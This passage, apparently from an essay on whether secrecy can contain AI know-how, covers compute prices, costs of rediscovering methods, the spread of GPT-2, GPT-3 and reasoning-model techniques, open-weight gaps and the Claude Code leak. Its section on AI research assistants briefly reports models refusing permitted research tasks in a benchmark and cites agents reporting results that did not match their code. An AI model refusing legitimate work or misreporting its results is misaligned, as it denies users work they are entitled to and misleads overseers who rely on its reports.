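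Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, had argued much the same from the history of the field, although he thought real changes in method were beginning to matter more. Ho finds the idea plausible. He notes that DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so progress of tenfold a year would make it a million times as efficient as GPT-2, but the two designs don't look different enough to explain so large a gain.

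Patel and Han expect data quality to matter less for large models, which have room to absorb mediocre text. They also tested the models on fairly easy questions and compared only different selections from the public web. Leading companies now spend billions of dollars a year on data that nobody else has, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

Secrecy protects methods and data differently. A technique for filtering web pages is know-how, and an outsider who learned it could apply it to the same public web. Outsiders can't rediscover data such as a private collection of expert-written answers by thinking, and an employee can't memorize it. But a thief can copy the files, and a competitor with enough money can pay other experts to write something similar. If much of the advantage that Mertens and colleagues measured lies in data, it should be harder to lose through gossip and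 staff turnover than a method would be, but easier for competitors to buy.

### If everyone had enough chips

People who think secrecy can contain AI know-how can fairly say that some developers get far more out of their compute than others, and that the published measurements leave out the methods companies now guard most closely. Their opponents can say that compute has mattered more at the frontier, and that no single company seems to hide anything its largest rivals can't match. On the scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues built, the ten best models of late 2025 lay within 0.2 units of one another while the frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year, so the best model was only about four months ahead of the tenth.

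Good methods don't seem to make up for a serious shortage of chips either. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers companies with a tenth of the frontier's compute and concludes that they probably can't close the gap. A trick that helps both sides equally leaves the gap at ten to one, and the side with more compute can run more experiments. Companies that copy methods still have to run experiments to find out what works. Training on a stronger model's outputs helps more, but probably severalfold rather than tenfold. At present, many outsiders would remain behind even if every secret leaked.

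If hardware were plentiful, secret methods would matter more than they do now, though they still might not explain most of the differences in performance. In the full set of 809 models, compute explains 32% of those differences, and the developer explains 14%. If everyone had the same compute, the developer's share of the remaining differences would be about a fifth. Nearly all the rest would be specific to individual models, but some of that also comes from methods, since a company that finds a new technique halfway through the period doesn't use it in its earlier models.

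If hardware were widely available, scale-dependent methods would also matter more in absolute terms, since outsiders with large clusters would lose more by not knowing them. But those outsiders could also run the large experiments that show which ideas keep working at scale. Hardly anyone outside the leading companies can afford such experiments today.

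## What cheaper and more plentiful computing does to a secret

Anyone with a credit card can rent an AI chip. In mid-October 2026, an hour on an H100 cost $2.74 in actual transactions, and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 10²¹ operations cost about $1,900 at the lower price. This shows roughly what outsiders can already afford.

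### Who has enough hardware in late 2026

Many people can afford to run a good model. The weights of the top open-weight models take up around a terabyte, so holding them in memory takes two servers with eight H100s each. Renting both costs about $44 an hour, which a small company can easily afford and an individual could afford for an evening. Smaller open-weight models run on an ordinary home computer.

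Owning the hardware for a large model is harder. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compares 102 chips that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025. At release prices, operations per second per dollar rose by 41% a year, doubling about every two years, while memory per dollar rose by only 9% a year, doubling about every eight. A model needs to fit in memory to run at a reasonable speed, so the hardware for running a model of a given size gets cheaper much more slowly than the hardware for training it. Memory chips are also scarce in late 2026. The newest chip in the study draws 1,100 watts, so a server with eight of them uses several times as much electricity as an average home.

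Small experiments are affordable too. Eight H100s cost about $16,000 a month to rent, which many start-ups and university laboratories can manage.

Frontier training is far more expensive. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, which the largest runs exceed, would cost about $190 million at October rental prices. That covers only the final run, not the failed experiments, the data or the staff. If the price of computing fell by a factor of 1.4 every year, the cost of the same run would still take about 16 years to fall to $1 million.

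The price of computing isn't falling at the moment. Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in one quarter of 2026, 110% more than a year earlier. Used chips could bring computing to people with small budgets, but existing customers are holding on to them. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors in November that customers were renewing long leases on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, at up to twice the original price, according to 东方财富网's Chinese report on the call, *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026). Newer chips rent for much more. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts them at $9.52 and $10.85 an hour at the end of November. Rising costs have also led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the 2028 financial year, as Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates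 $20 billion*.

The average price that customers paid to use other people's AI models fell by 39% between October and November, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026), even though chip rents rose. Some of the fall may come from customers switching to cheaper models. Either way, cheap access to a model gives outsiders more AI without giving them any hardware, so the price of AI services is a poor guide to how widely available computing is.

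Outsiders have enough hardware to run good models and test ideas on a small scale, but nearly all of them still lack enough to train a frontier model.

### What happens when the same money buys more

The price of computing will probably start falling again at some point. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* describes what follows from this with a simple formula:

p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

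Here i is the money a developer spends on training. The function fₕ converts i into a number of operations, depending on the price of hardware, and fₐ converts those operations into the finished model's performance p, depending on how good the methods are. Both functions improve over time, which has two effects. A given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it (the access effect). A given amount of money also buys more performance, so the biggest spenders reach new levels first (the performance effect).

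The access effect can be very large. Training a program to recognise the contents of photographs with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

GPT-3 provides a more recent comparison for language models. OpenAI trained it in 2020 with about 3 × 10²³ operations, which cost at least $4.6 million in rented computing. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed that it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price. What a match would cost in October 2026 depends on which methods the outsider knows:

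| Methods the outsider has | Rough cost of matching GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Those of 2020 | $600,000 |
| Methods that improved 1.6-fold a year since then | $35,000 |
| Methods that improved threefold a year since then | $800 |

The slower rate is Patel and Han's estimate, and the faster one is Ho and colleagues'. Given the doubts about the faster rate, $800 is probably too low. But the first row doesn't depend on any estimate of progress in methods. It shows roughly what would have happened if every improvement since 2020 had stayed secret. Cheaper hardware alone would have cut the price by a factor of about eight, and outsiders would now be paying at least 17 times as much as they would with public methods. A start-up with a little funding could still afford $600,000, so complete secrecy would have slowed the access effect a great deal without stopping it.

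The performance effect makes it harder for outsiders to keep up. Leading companies also benefited from cheaper chips and better methods, and they increased their spending. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, about 22 times as much as GPT-3. Someone who can afford to train a GPT-3 today gets a model that was impressive six years ago.

Whether cheap computing defeats a secret depends on what the secret was supposed to prevent. If a model becomes dangerous at some fixed level of ability, the access effect eventually brings that level within everyone's budget, and it hardly matters that the leaders have better models by then. If the secret was supposed to stop a rival from catching up, the leaders can stay ahead for as long as extra ability is useful. It is now of little use for reading handwritten digits, which programs have done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. In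 other areas, such as automated trading, a tiny advantage can be very profitable.

Pilz and his co-authors suggest that the leaders could use their head start for defence, for instance by finding and fixing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They are less hopeful about biology, where a somewhat weaker model might design a toxic agent for which a better model can't find a cure. In that case, the extra time gained through secrecy would help much less.

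The basic formula assumes that everyone gets the same improvements at the same time. Its inventors later drop this assumption and say that advances at the frontier companies now spread "only through leaks or parallel innovation", mainly when employees change jobs. They also note that Google, Amazon and others design some of their own chips and probably pay less for them than their customers do. A few companies may therefore have cheaper hardware as well as better methods.

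### Whether small budgets ever catch up

*Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a workshop paper from July 2026, uses similar assumptions to model the long run. It compares a frontier developer, whose spending on computing grows exponentially, with a "meek" developer, whose spending stays the same. Both get cheaper chips and better methods, so effective compute grows exponentially for both, but faster for the frontier developer.

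Suppose that both start with effective compute C₀. The meek developer's grows by a factor of a each year and the frontier developer's by a larger factor b. If P(C) is the performance that compute C buys on some metric, the gap after t years is

P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀)

The paper calls a metric "meek" if this gap shrinks to zero for every choice of a, b and C₀, and "mighty" otherwise. It proves that every metric with an upper limit, such as a score out of 100, is meek, because both developers end up close to the limit. A metric without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C (provided its growth is reasonably regular). Squaring the compute adds only a constant to log log C, and few useful metrics grow so slowly.

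The same two developers can converge on one metric and diverge on another. Suppose that an AI system carries out tasks step by step, and that halving its error rate per step takes about 90 times as much compute, a figure the paper derives from the Chinchilla rule. Both developers start with systems that get 90% of steps right. The small developer's effective compute grows fourfold a year, while the frontier developer's grows twelvefold because it also triples its spending each year.

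| Year | Steps right, small developer | Steps right, frontier developer | Longest task completed half the time, small developer | Longest task completed half the time, frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 7 steps | 7 steps |
| 5 | 96.6% | 98.5% | 20 steps | 47 steps |
| 10 | 98.8% | 99.8% | 58 steps | 318 steps |
| 20 | 99.86% | 99.995% | 495 steps | 14,600 steps |

The gap in accuracy between the leader's system and an outsider's widens at first and then almost disappears. The gap in the length of task they can complete keeps growing, because a tiny difference in accuracy has a large effect over thousands of steps. By the end, the outsider's system would be nearly as good as the leader's at answering a few dangerous questions correctly, but far behind at running a long research project unaided.

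The last row can't happen, because spending that tripled every year for twenty years would grow 3.5 billion-fold. According to the paper, frontier spending may stop growing exponentially if revenue doesn't keep up, and the gap in computing could then start to shrink. The paper's theorem still holds if compute grows as a power of time, which is much slower than exponential growth, but it may not hold if growth is slower still.

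Secret methods slow the small developer's growth. In the paper's model, as long as some progress is shared, secrecy only delays catching up, but the delay may be very long. After ten years, the small developer in the example gets 98.8% of steps right. If every new method stayed secret, only cheaper chips would help, so its effective compute would grow by a factor of 1.4 a year instead of four, and reaching the same accuracy would take 41 years. Someone trying to contain a dangerous capability would probably be very happy with that. The proof that outsiders catch up is therefore weak evidence against containment, although it shows that containment would have to cover nearly the whole field.

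### What it costs to rediscover a method

Keeping nearly the whole field secret is difficult if outsiders can run their own experiments. Barnett's catalogue of 36 pretraining methods indicates how much computing such experiments take. He drew the methods from five models, the first three generations of Meta's Llama and two from DeepSeek, because their developers had described the training in detail. He chose methods these models used, rather than the ones researchers cite most often, and found the paper that introduced each.

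To estimate the total computing behind a method, Barnett calculated how many operations it took to train every model in the paper and added them up. This included the test versions that researchers train to see which parts of an idea matter. Some researchers gave him their figures privately. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips they used. Four of his examples show how modest the requirements could be:

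| Method | What it does | Hardware used, in H100s | Computing cost at October 2026 rents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into reusable pieces | 0.02 | $17 |
| Transformer (2017) | Processes all the words of a passage at once | 0.09 | $76 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Divides the memory needed for training among many chips | 50 | Negligible |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up transformers by moving less data around | 2.5 | $1,200 |

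ZeRO shows why Barnett measured total operations and hardware separately. It uses chips more efficiently without changing the resulting model, so its inventors could test it without training a model to completion. They needed many chips, but only briefly. A quarter of the 36 methods took a negligible number of operations.

About half of the methods would still have been possible if a regulator had limited everyone to eight H100s, or to the total number of operations used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019. That much computing now costs roughly $4,000. Barnett concludes that such limits would not dramatically slow progress in methods, and that American restrictions on chip exports probably don't slow it much in rival countries either. His count overstates the effect of a limit, because researchers with fewer chips could have run them for longer.

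The count applies as much to outsiders who can't afford computing as to those whose computing is restricted by regulation. For half of these methods, other people already had enough computing to find them first. Nearly any computer science department could have afforded the experiments behind the transformer, but nobody there had the idea, and cheaper chips wouldn't have changed that. Cheaper chips make more difference to methods that need large experiments, because the price of chips is now part of what keeps those methods secret.

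If only one idea in twenty works, including failed attempts raises the computing cost of the transformer from $76 to about $1,500 and that of FlashAttention from $1,200 to $24,000. The wages of the people involved would still be far higher.

For outsiders, the trend is more worrying. Among methods that took a significant amount of computing, the number of operations rose about 2.5-fold a year. A dollar buys at most 1.4 times as much computing each year, so the cost of a typical new method has been rising by roughly 80% a year. If this continues, the median method of 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations, or about $1.9 million at October rental prices. An outsider with a fixed budget would then be able to rediscover a shrinking share of new methods, even as hardware got cheaper.

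It isn't clear whether researchers need all this computing or just use it because they have it. If the ideas that take little computing to find are running out, researchers do need it, and recent secrets should be safer than old ones. But Barnett found that experiments used more operations where researchers had more hardware. He expects that researchers with less would run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones sooner. Chinese developers working under export restrictions would be a good test, but he has too little data to settle the question.

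The larger problem is that Barnett could only study published methods. He also left out post-training, where many of the current secrets probably are. Post-training used much less computing than pretraining when he wrote, so its methods may have taken less computing to discover. But methods whose value appears only at large scale should be among the last that outsiders rediscover.

### When AI designs the experiments

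Until recently an outsider also needed skilled people to decide which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI models can make these decisions, using eight open-ended research tasks on subjects such as selecting training data and improving a finished model. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results. The same separate AI agent always wrote the code and ran it on a single H100, so that better programming skills gave no model an advantage. Twenty-four human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, did the tasks under the same conditions. Models and experts had up to 40 hours of chip time per task.

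The main result is a "compute multiplier". If the best human attempt took 40 hours to reach a score and the model reached it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model in the test, averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the chip, while an attempt by an expert cost $9,123, mostly wages. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

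The model's final results were less impressive than its speed. After the full 40 hours, it was only 14% ahead of the best experts, and progress on this measure has not suddenly accelerated.

If an outside team needed four years of experiments to find a secret method, a multiplier of 2.3 would cut that to about 21 months on the same hardware. This assumes that the advantage carries over to real research, which is doubtful because the tasks were small, someone else had chosen the problem, and the model always had a clear score to improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from two other models on half of the tasks, the models' multipliers fell by about half. *rTaste* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents start from a published paper and choose what to test, cites studies in which such agents often failed to finish their experiments, reported results that didn't match their code, or misjudged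 whether they had enough evidence.

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked how original the models were. An AI model classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component that wasn't already in the literature. The more efficient ones mostly combined known methods. The human experts didn't invent anything either, and 72% of their submissions were also combinations. Forty hours on one chip is very little time to invent something, so these results don't show that AI can't rediscover a really new idea. If companies' secrets are mostly small improvements and clever combinations, an AI that is good at combining known methods threatens most of them, even if it would never have invented the transformer.

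Outsiders can use these systems too. Anyone can pay to use Opus 5.5. GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, which scored 0.59 and 0.45, come from Chinese developers that have released the weights of many of their models. Those scores mean they are about half as efficient as the best experts, but nobody has to pay them a salary. On the recent trend, a score of 0.59 is only about six months behind a score of 2.3.

But leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released. If a company uses a model internally for six months before selling it, and the multiplier keeps doubling every three months, its researchers have a model four times as efficient as anything outsiders can rent. They can also afford to let it think longer. Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking while its experiments ran. This seems to have made it about 1.4 times as efficient for 53% more money, though the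 estimate is uncertain.

A crude calculation shows how both sides might fare. Multiply the number of chips that each side has for experiments by the efficiency of its AI researcher, with human experts counting as 1:

| | Outsider with 8 chips | Company with 10,000 chips | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 8 | 10,000 | 1,250 |
| AI, with the company's model four times as good | 18 | 92,000 | 5,000 |

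The outsider now does research more than twice as fast, yet has fallen four times further behind. (The real effect is harder to predict, because *TasteVal* measured how much time a model saves on one chip, and ten thousand chips working in parallel can't simply replace a longer series of experiments.) How long an existing secret lasts depends only on the outsider's own speed, so AI should shorten that time. But the company also finds new methods faster and can keep them secret. AI research assistants therefore help an outsider find a particular method but make it harder to catch up with the company.

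Companies can also refuse to sell this kind of help. Opus 5.5 and another Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, refused one of the eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn left out an earlier version, Fable 5.0, because it refused most of them. Whatever the reason for these refusals, a company could train the models it sells to refuse AI research while its own staff use an unrestricted version. It couldn't do the same to a model that people have already downloaded. An outsider trying to uncover a company's methods can therefore rely most on the best open-weight model, even if a better model is for sale.

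## How AI techniques have spread so far

Until 2019, AI researchers normally put their papers, code and trained models online together. Since then, the leading companies have withheld the weights of their best models and, later, the methods behind them. Competitors have tried to catch up each time. These cases show what held competitors back and for how long, but they do not isolate the effect of secrecy, because the competitors usually lacked hardware as well as knowledge.

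### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fluent paragraphs on almost any subject. OpenAI published a paper and the code for the network's structure, but withheld the training code, the data and the weights of the largest version. It feared people would use the model to mass-produce disinformation, so it planned to release larger versions in stages while it watched for misuse.

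Shevlane, in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, traced how others caught up:

| 2019 | Who | What they trained | What they released |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI | Grover, a similar model specialised in fake news articles | The training code at once, the largest model in September |
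| June | Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany | An attempted copy of the largest GPT-2, which turned out worse | He announced a release, then decided against it |
| August | Two graduate students at Brown University | A copy slightly worse than the original | The weights |
| September | Salesforce | CTRL, slightly larger than GPT-2 | The weights |

OpenAI released the largest GPT-2 in November, partly because similar models were already available. Shevlane estimates that a malicious user would have had to wait four to seven months to download a comparable model.

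Lack of skill did not slow these people much. Leahy, who had never worked with a transformer before, spent about 200 hours on the project and told Shevlane that OpenAI's published code was "basically 80% of what you need". Grover's lead author thought Leahy had got nearly everything right and mainly needed more data.

Computing power was a bigger obstacle, but Google provided it for free because it wanted researchers to train large models on its own chips instead of Nvidia's. It gave Leahy the use of hardware worth about $43,000 and gave the Brown students about $500,000 worth. The students trained ten versions, and the first was the best. One of them thought a patient person could have done the job for under $10,000.

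Voluntary restraint also helped delay the spread of GPT-2. Researchers at Nvidia, AI21 Labs and Facebook trained similar models and kept the weights to themselves, although AI21 thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger. Leahy changed his mind about releasing his own version after a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that the field should get used to caution before it built far more dangerous systems. But such restraint fails as soon as one capable group refuses to take part, and Leahy thought most people who had studied AI as undergraduates could have done what he did.

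OpenAI's method was mostly public from the start, so the delay of about half a year measures how long outsiders took to rebuild a model from a published description when someone else paid for the hardware.

### GPT-3

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020, but kept the weights private and sold access to the model. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, and this time Leahy couldn't build a copy by himself. He told Shevlane that GPT-2 fitted on a single chip, but that training a model like GPT-3 meant splitting it across many machines, which took five to ten good engineers.

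EleutherAI, a group of volunteers, set out to replicate GPT-3. Google couldn't lend them enough chips, and by December 2020 the volunteers were ready to give up. Then CoreWeave, a former Bitcoin-mining company moving into cloud computing, offered free use of its hardware in return for help testing it. A worldwide chip shortage delayed the hardware. In February 2022 EleutherAI released a model about a ninth the size of GPT-3.

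Ben Cottier studied nine models similar to GPT-3 for Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. By December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, DeepMind had trained a better model, Gopher, which it announced a year later. The first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 itself was Meta's OPT-175B, which came 23 months after the paper. Cottier considers the cost of computing the main obstacle, followed by a lack of engineering expertise. He doesn't think that a lack of data or knowledge of the methods held anyone back much.

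The two main obstacles to copying GPT-3, computing cost and engineering difficulty, both shrank with time. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent about $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including experiments and failed attempts, and that Meta spent about $6 million on its copy. Meta had better chips, and by then other developers had published software for training a model on many machines at once.

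Cottier also estimated that in 2022 only the top three to seven AI laboratories had the staff and hardware to reproduce GPT-3 on a total computing budget of about $2 million. A developer with $10 million could afford mistakes and inefficient training, and would need only about four people with a combined two years' experience of training large models. These are rough guesses, but they suggest that plentiful hardware can make up for some missing know-how, contrary to what the case for containment assumes.

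However, the ranking doesn't show that secret methods are a weak barrier, because OpenAI had described GPT-3's design in its paper and ignorance of the design was therefore unlikely to rank high. The closest thing to a secret was that such models were worth building. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips, but in Cottier's view they didn't appreciate how useful such models would be or how predictably they improved with scale. They learned this from the GPT-3 paper and the excitement that followed it. If OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor its earlier research on scale, he thinks another developer would have made one of these discoveries after about six months (90% interval: 1 to 18 months).

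### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's reasoning models are a better test, because the company withheld the method as well as the weights. The project existed by November 2023, when journalists reported rumours of it under the name Q*. OpenAI released a preview of the resulting model, o1, on 12 September 2024. In *How useful is the information you get*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders count this as ten months of secrecy. They have also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about the method. James Ellis made the opposite mistake at GCHQ in 1976 by underestimating outsiders.

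Competitors learned from OpenAI's announcement that the company had used reinforcement learning to train the model to work through a problem in a long "chain of thought" before answering. The model's scores kept rising with more of this training and with more time to work on a problem. OpenAI showed a few complete examples in which the model identified its own mistakes and tried something else. It did not disclose the learning algorithm, how it rewarded the model, which training problems it used or how much computing the training took, and it hid the full chain of thought from users.

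The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, with its weights and a paper on the method, on 20 January 2025, 130 days after the o1 preview. The core of the method is surprisingly simple. The model writes a group of answers to the same maths or programming problem, and an ordinary program checks which ones are correct. Each answer earns a reward r, and the training algorithm compares it with the rest of the group:

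A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

A positive A makes the model more likely to produce similar answers, and a negative A makes it less likely to. Suppose one answer in four is right and scores 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is +1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem, so a developer needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

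DeepSeek had published this algorithm in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. The R1 paper showed that the algorithm was almost enough by itself, given a strong enough model to start from. DeepSeek gave a trial version, R1-Zero, no worked examples of reasoning at this stage, and its score on a hard American maths competition still rose from 15.6% to 71%. For the final model, DeepSeek added further rounds of training and several thousand worked examples, partly to make the reasoning readable. R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition, compared with 79.2% for o1.

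DeepSeek also described two approaches that were more complicated and had not worked for it. One graded every step of the reasoning, and the other searched through a tree of possible steps. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 relied on a similar method. An informant at OpenAI might have made those experiments unnecessary for DeepSeek.

Hardware was not much of an obstacle. DeepSeek later reported that the computing for R1's reasoning training cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the final training run of the model it started from. DeepSeek had released a preview of its reasoning model in November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI's preview. Several other developers were about as quick. Alibaba released a reasoning model the same month, and Google followed in December. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, described a similarly simple method in the same week as R1's release.

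People still disagree about how much of R1 was DeepSeek's own work. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on outputs from OpenAI's models. Researchers who later tested DeepSeek's starting model found that it sometimes checked and corrected itself before the reinforcement learning. The training may therefore have strengthened a habit the model had already picked up from its pretraining text, which included text written by other AI models.

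It is also doubtful that R1 was as useful as o1. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that no one used R1 for economically valuable work, in contrast to the open-weight models of mid-2026. That is probably an exaggeration, but DeepSeek may well have matched o1's test scores before it matched o1's practical value.

The method was very valuable. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the best score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way. A company that never learned the method might have fallen another eight points behind each year. Yet several outsiders matched it within a few months of learning that it worked and roughly what it involved. None had publicly done so in the ten months before, although DeepSeek had the algorithm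 for most of that time. Public-key cryptography followed a similar course after June 1976.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, made the latest measurement of the gap between open-weight and proprietary models on 3 December. He takes an open-weight model's score on a combined index of benchmarks and finds the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model scored at least as high. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before the measurement. The date of measurement matters because the gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. It was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on 3 December.

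Epoch AI reduces this problem by averaging the comparison over every day from January to late May 2026. It counts an open-weight model as level with an older leading model unless the older model is better by a statistically significant margin, which makes the gap look smaller. The average difference was eight points on the Capabilities Index, or about seven months of progress at the frontier's rate of 14 points a year.

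The choice of test may affect the measured gap even more. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 in April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) used benchmarks it had fixed in advance, some of them private, and found V4 much further behind. Developers of open-weight models may tune them more heavily to public benchmarks.

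The gap between open-weight and frontier models also varies by subject. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) describes a British government comparison of hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* compares hacking ability and how well models understand photographs of half-assembled furniture.

| Source | What the test covered | Open-weight models behind by |
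|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Combined benchmarks, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Combined benchmarks, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Semafor | Hacking, August 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 in five subjects, April 2026 | About 8 months |

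The gap has several causes, so these figures do not simply measure how long a secret lasts. One cause is that developers of open-weight models generally have much less computing power. According to Epoch AI's data, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about an eleventh of a speculative estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only 1.8 points lower. If those figures are roughly right, Moonshot had good methods, unless it got much of the model's ability another way.

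Buck and Anders think that open-weight developers probably used a lot of distillation to catch up. If so, the gap in scores between open and closed models understates how far behind the open developers' methods are. The gap also leaves out any better models that companies have trained but not released. But some of what closed companies do is public, so part of the catching up involves no secrets.

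Open-weight developers' lack of computing power makes the gap larger than secrecy alone would, while distillation and unreleased models make it look smaller. Isolating the effect of secrecy would require an outside developer with as much computing power as the leaders and no access to their outputs, but none seems to exist. The figures show that today's mix of secrecy and superior hardware has kept the best open-weight developers behind the models on sale, but by less than a year.

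### What insiders know that others don't

Buck and Anders tried to estimate how much outsiders miss. Buck, who does AI safety research outside the companies, guesses that the private information he would see by working at a frontier company would be about as useful to him as seeing now everything he would otherwise learn over the next 2.5 months. The median estimate among the company employees he has asked is similar.

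Buck and Anders think technical methods have been the least important part of what insiders know. They would learn more from how companies train models to behave safely, and from early knowledge of what new models can do. OpenAI, for example, finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. They do give some examples of important secret methods, including the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size against data, which people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew before DeepMind published it. The two companies' silence preserved their advantage only until then.

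Insiders disagree about how much they learn. Some employees told Buck that private information about training had moderately changed their view of how dangerous AI is likely to be, while others said it had made little difference. They may have seen different things. Employees have to wait for news of other companies like everybody else, and compartmentalisation hides part of what their own company knows. Buck and Anders guess that a technical employee still learns more than half of what the chief executive knows and a well-informed outsider does not. But insiders can be badly wrong about competitors. Most people at American AI companies did not expect DeepSeek-V3, the model behind R1, to be as good as it was.

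The estimate of 2.5 months is weaker evidence about containment than it might seem. Buck is unusually well connected, and employees sometimes let slip what sounds to him like important proprietary information, so the estimate would probably be longer for someone without his contacts. He also asked what would help him make AI safer, not what he would need to build it.

Buck and Anders expect insiders' advantage to shrink for now, because competition forces companies to release models quickly. But if one company pulls far ahead by using AI for its own research, it will have less reason to release anything, and insiders could know much more than outsiders.

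### Engineers who change employers

An engineer who joins a competitor brings knowledge that isn't in any paper, including which ideas failed. California, where many of the leading companies are, doesn't enforce most non-compete agreements. Former employees still remember what they learned, though they may not take files with them, and prosecutors have charged some people with doing so.

Anthropic is the clearest example of know-how spreading when people change employers. Former OpenAI employees, including people who had led the work on GPT-3, founded the company in 2021. By that December it had described a language model with 52 billion weights. EleutherAI had started earlier but had no GPT-3 veterans, and its largest model two months later had only 20 billion weights. Anthropic also had over $100 million from investors, so experience explains only part of the difference.

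Meta's case partly supports both sides. It already owned one of the world's largest collections of AI chips when it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, but the models were widely considered a disappointment. That summer Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, reportedly offering some of them more than $100 million each. Several had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, which scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, about the level the best OpenAI and Anthropic models had reached two months earlier.

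It's hard to know how much of the recovery was due to the new staff, since Meta also spent heavily on chips and data. DeepSeek had published its method before the new staff moved, so their value probably lay more in experience and judgement than in any single secret. If so, a lack of know-how can hold back even an owner of abundant hardware, but a rich enough outsider can hire people who have it in less than a year. A government might be able to match Meta's offers, unlike a hobbyist or a criminal gang, but many researchers would refuse to work for a foreign rival.

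### The Claude Code leak

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. A software package that customers download included a debugging file from which anyone could recover about half a million lines of code. Anthropic blamed human error and had many copies taken down, but by then programmers had spread the code widely and begun rewriting it in other languages.

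Claude Code is the program that sends the model instructions, lets it read files and run commands, asks the user's permission for risky actions and decides what to keep in memory during a long task. Competitors could study all of this in the leaked code, along with some features Anthropic had not yet announced. They did not get the model's weights, training data or training methods, so the code would not have helped someone with a large cluster of chips build a model like Claude.

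The leak of Anthropic's source code was probably less valuable than its size suggests. The program already ran on customers' computers in a compressed form, which some people had partly deciphered. OpenAI and Google had already published the code of their equivalent programs. The leaked code also shows what Anthropic decided to do but mostly leaves out the experiments that led to those decisions.

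The leak matters for containment because it took only one wrongly packaged file, with no spy or disgruntled employee involved. Within hours, nobody could take the code back. If a company made the same mistake with its training code, outsiders would learn far more.

### Two solutions to the same problem

In October 2026 two companies' AI systems solved the same famous problem, 3-SAT, at almost the same time. The problem is to determine whether each variable in a logical formula can be set to "true" or "false" so that the whole formula is true. The formula is a list of three-part conditions, such as "a or b or not c", all of which must hold. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. Cleverer methods need fewer steps, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which dates from around 1999, was that the number of steps must still grow exponentially with n in the worst case.

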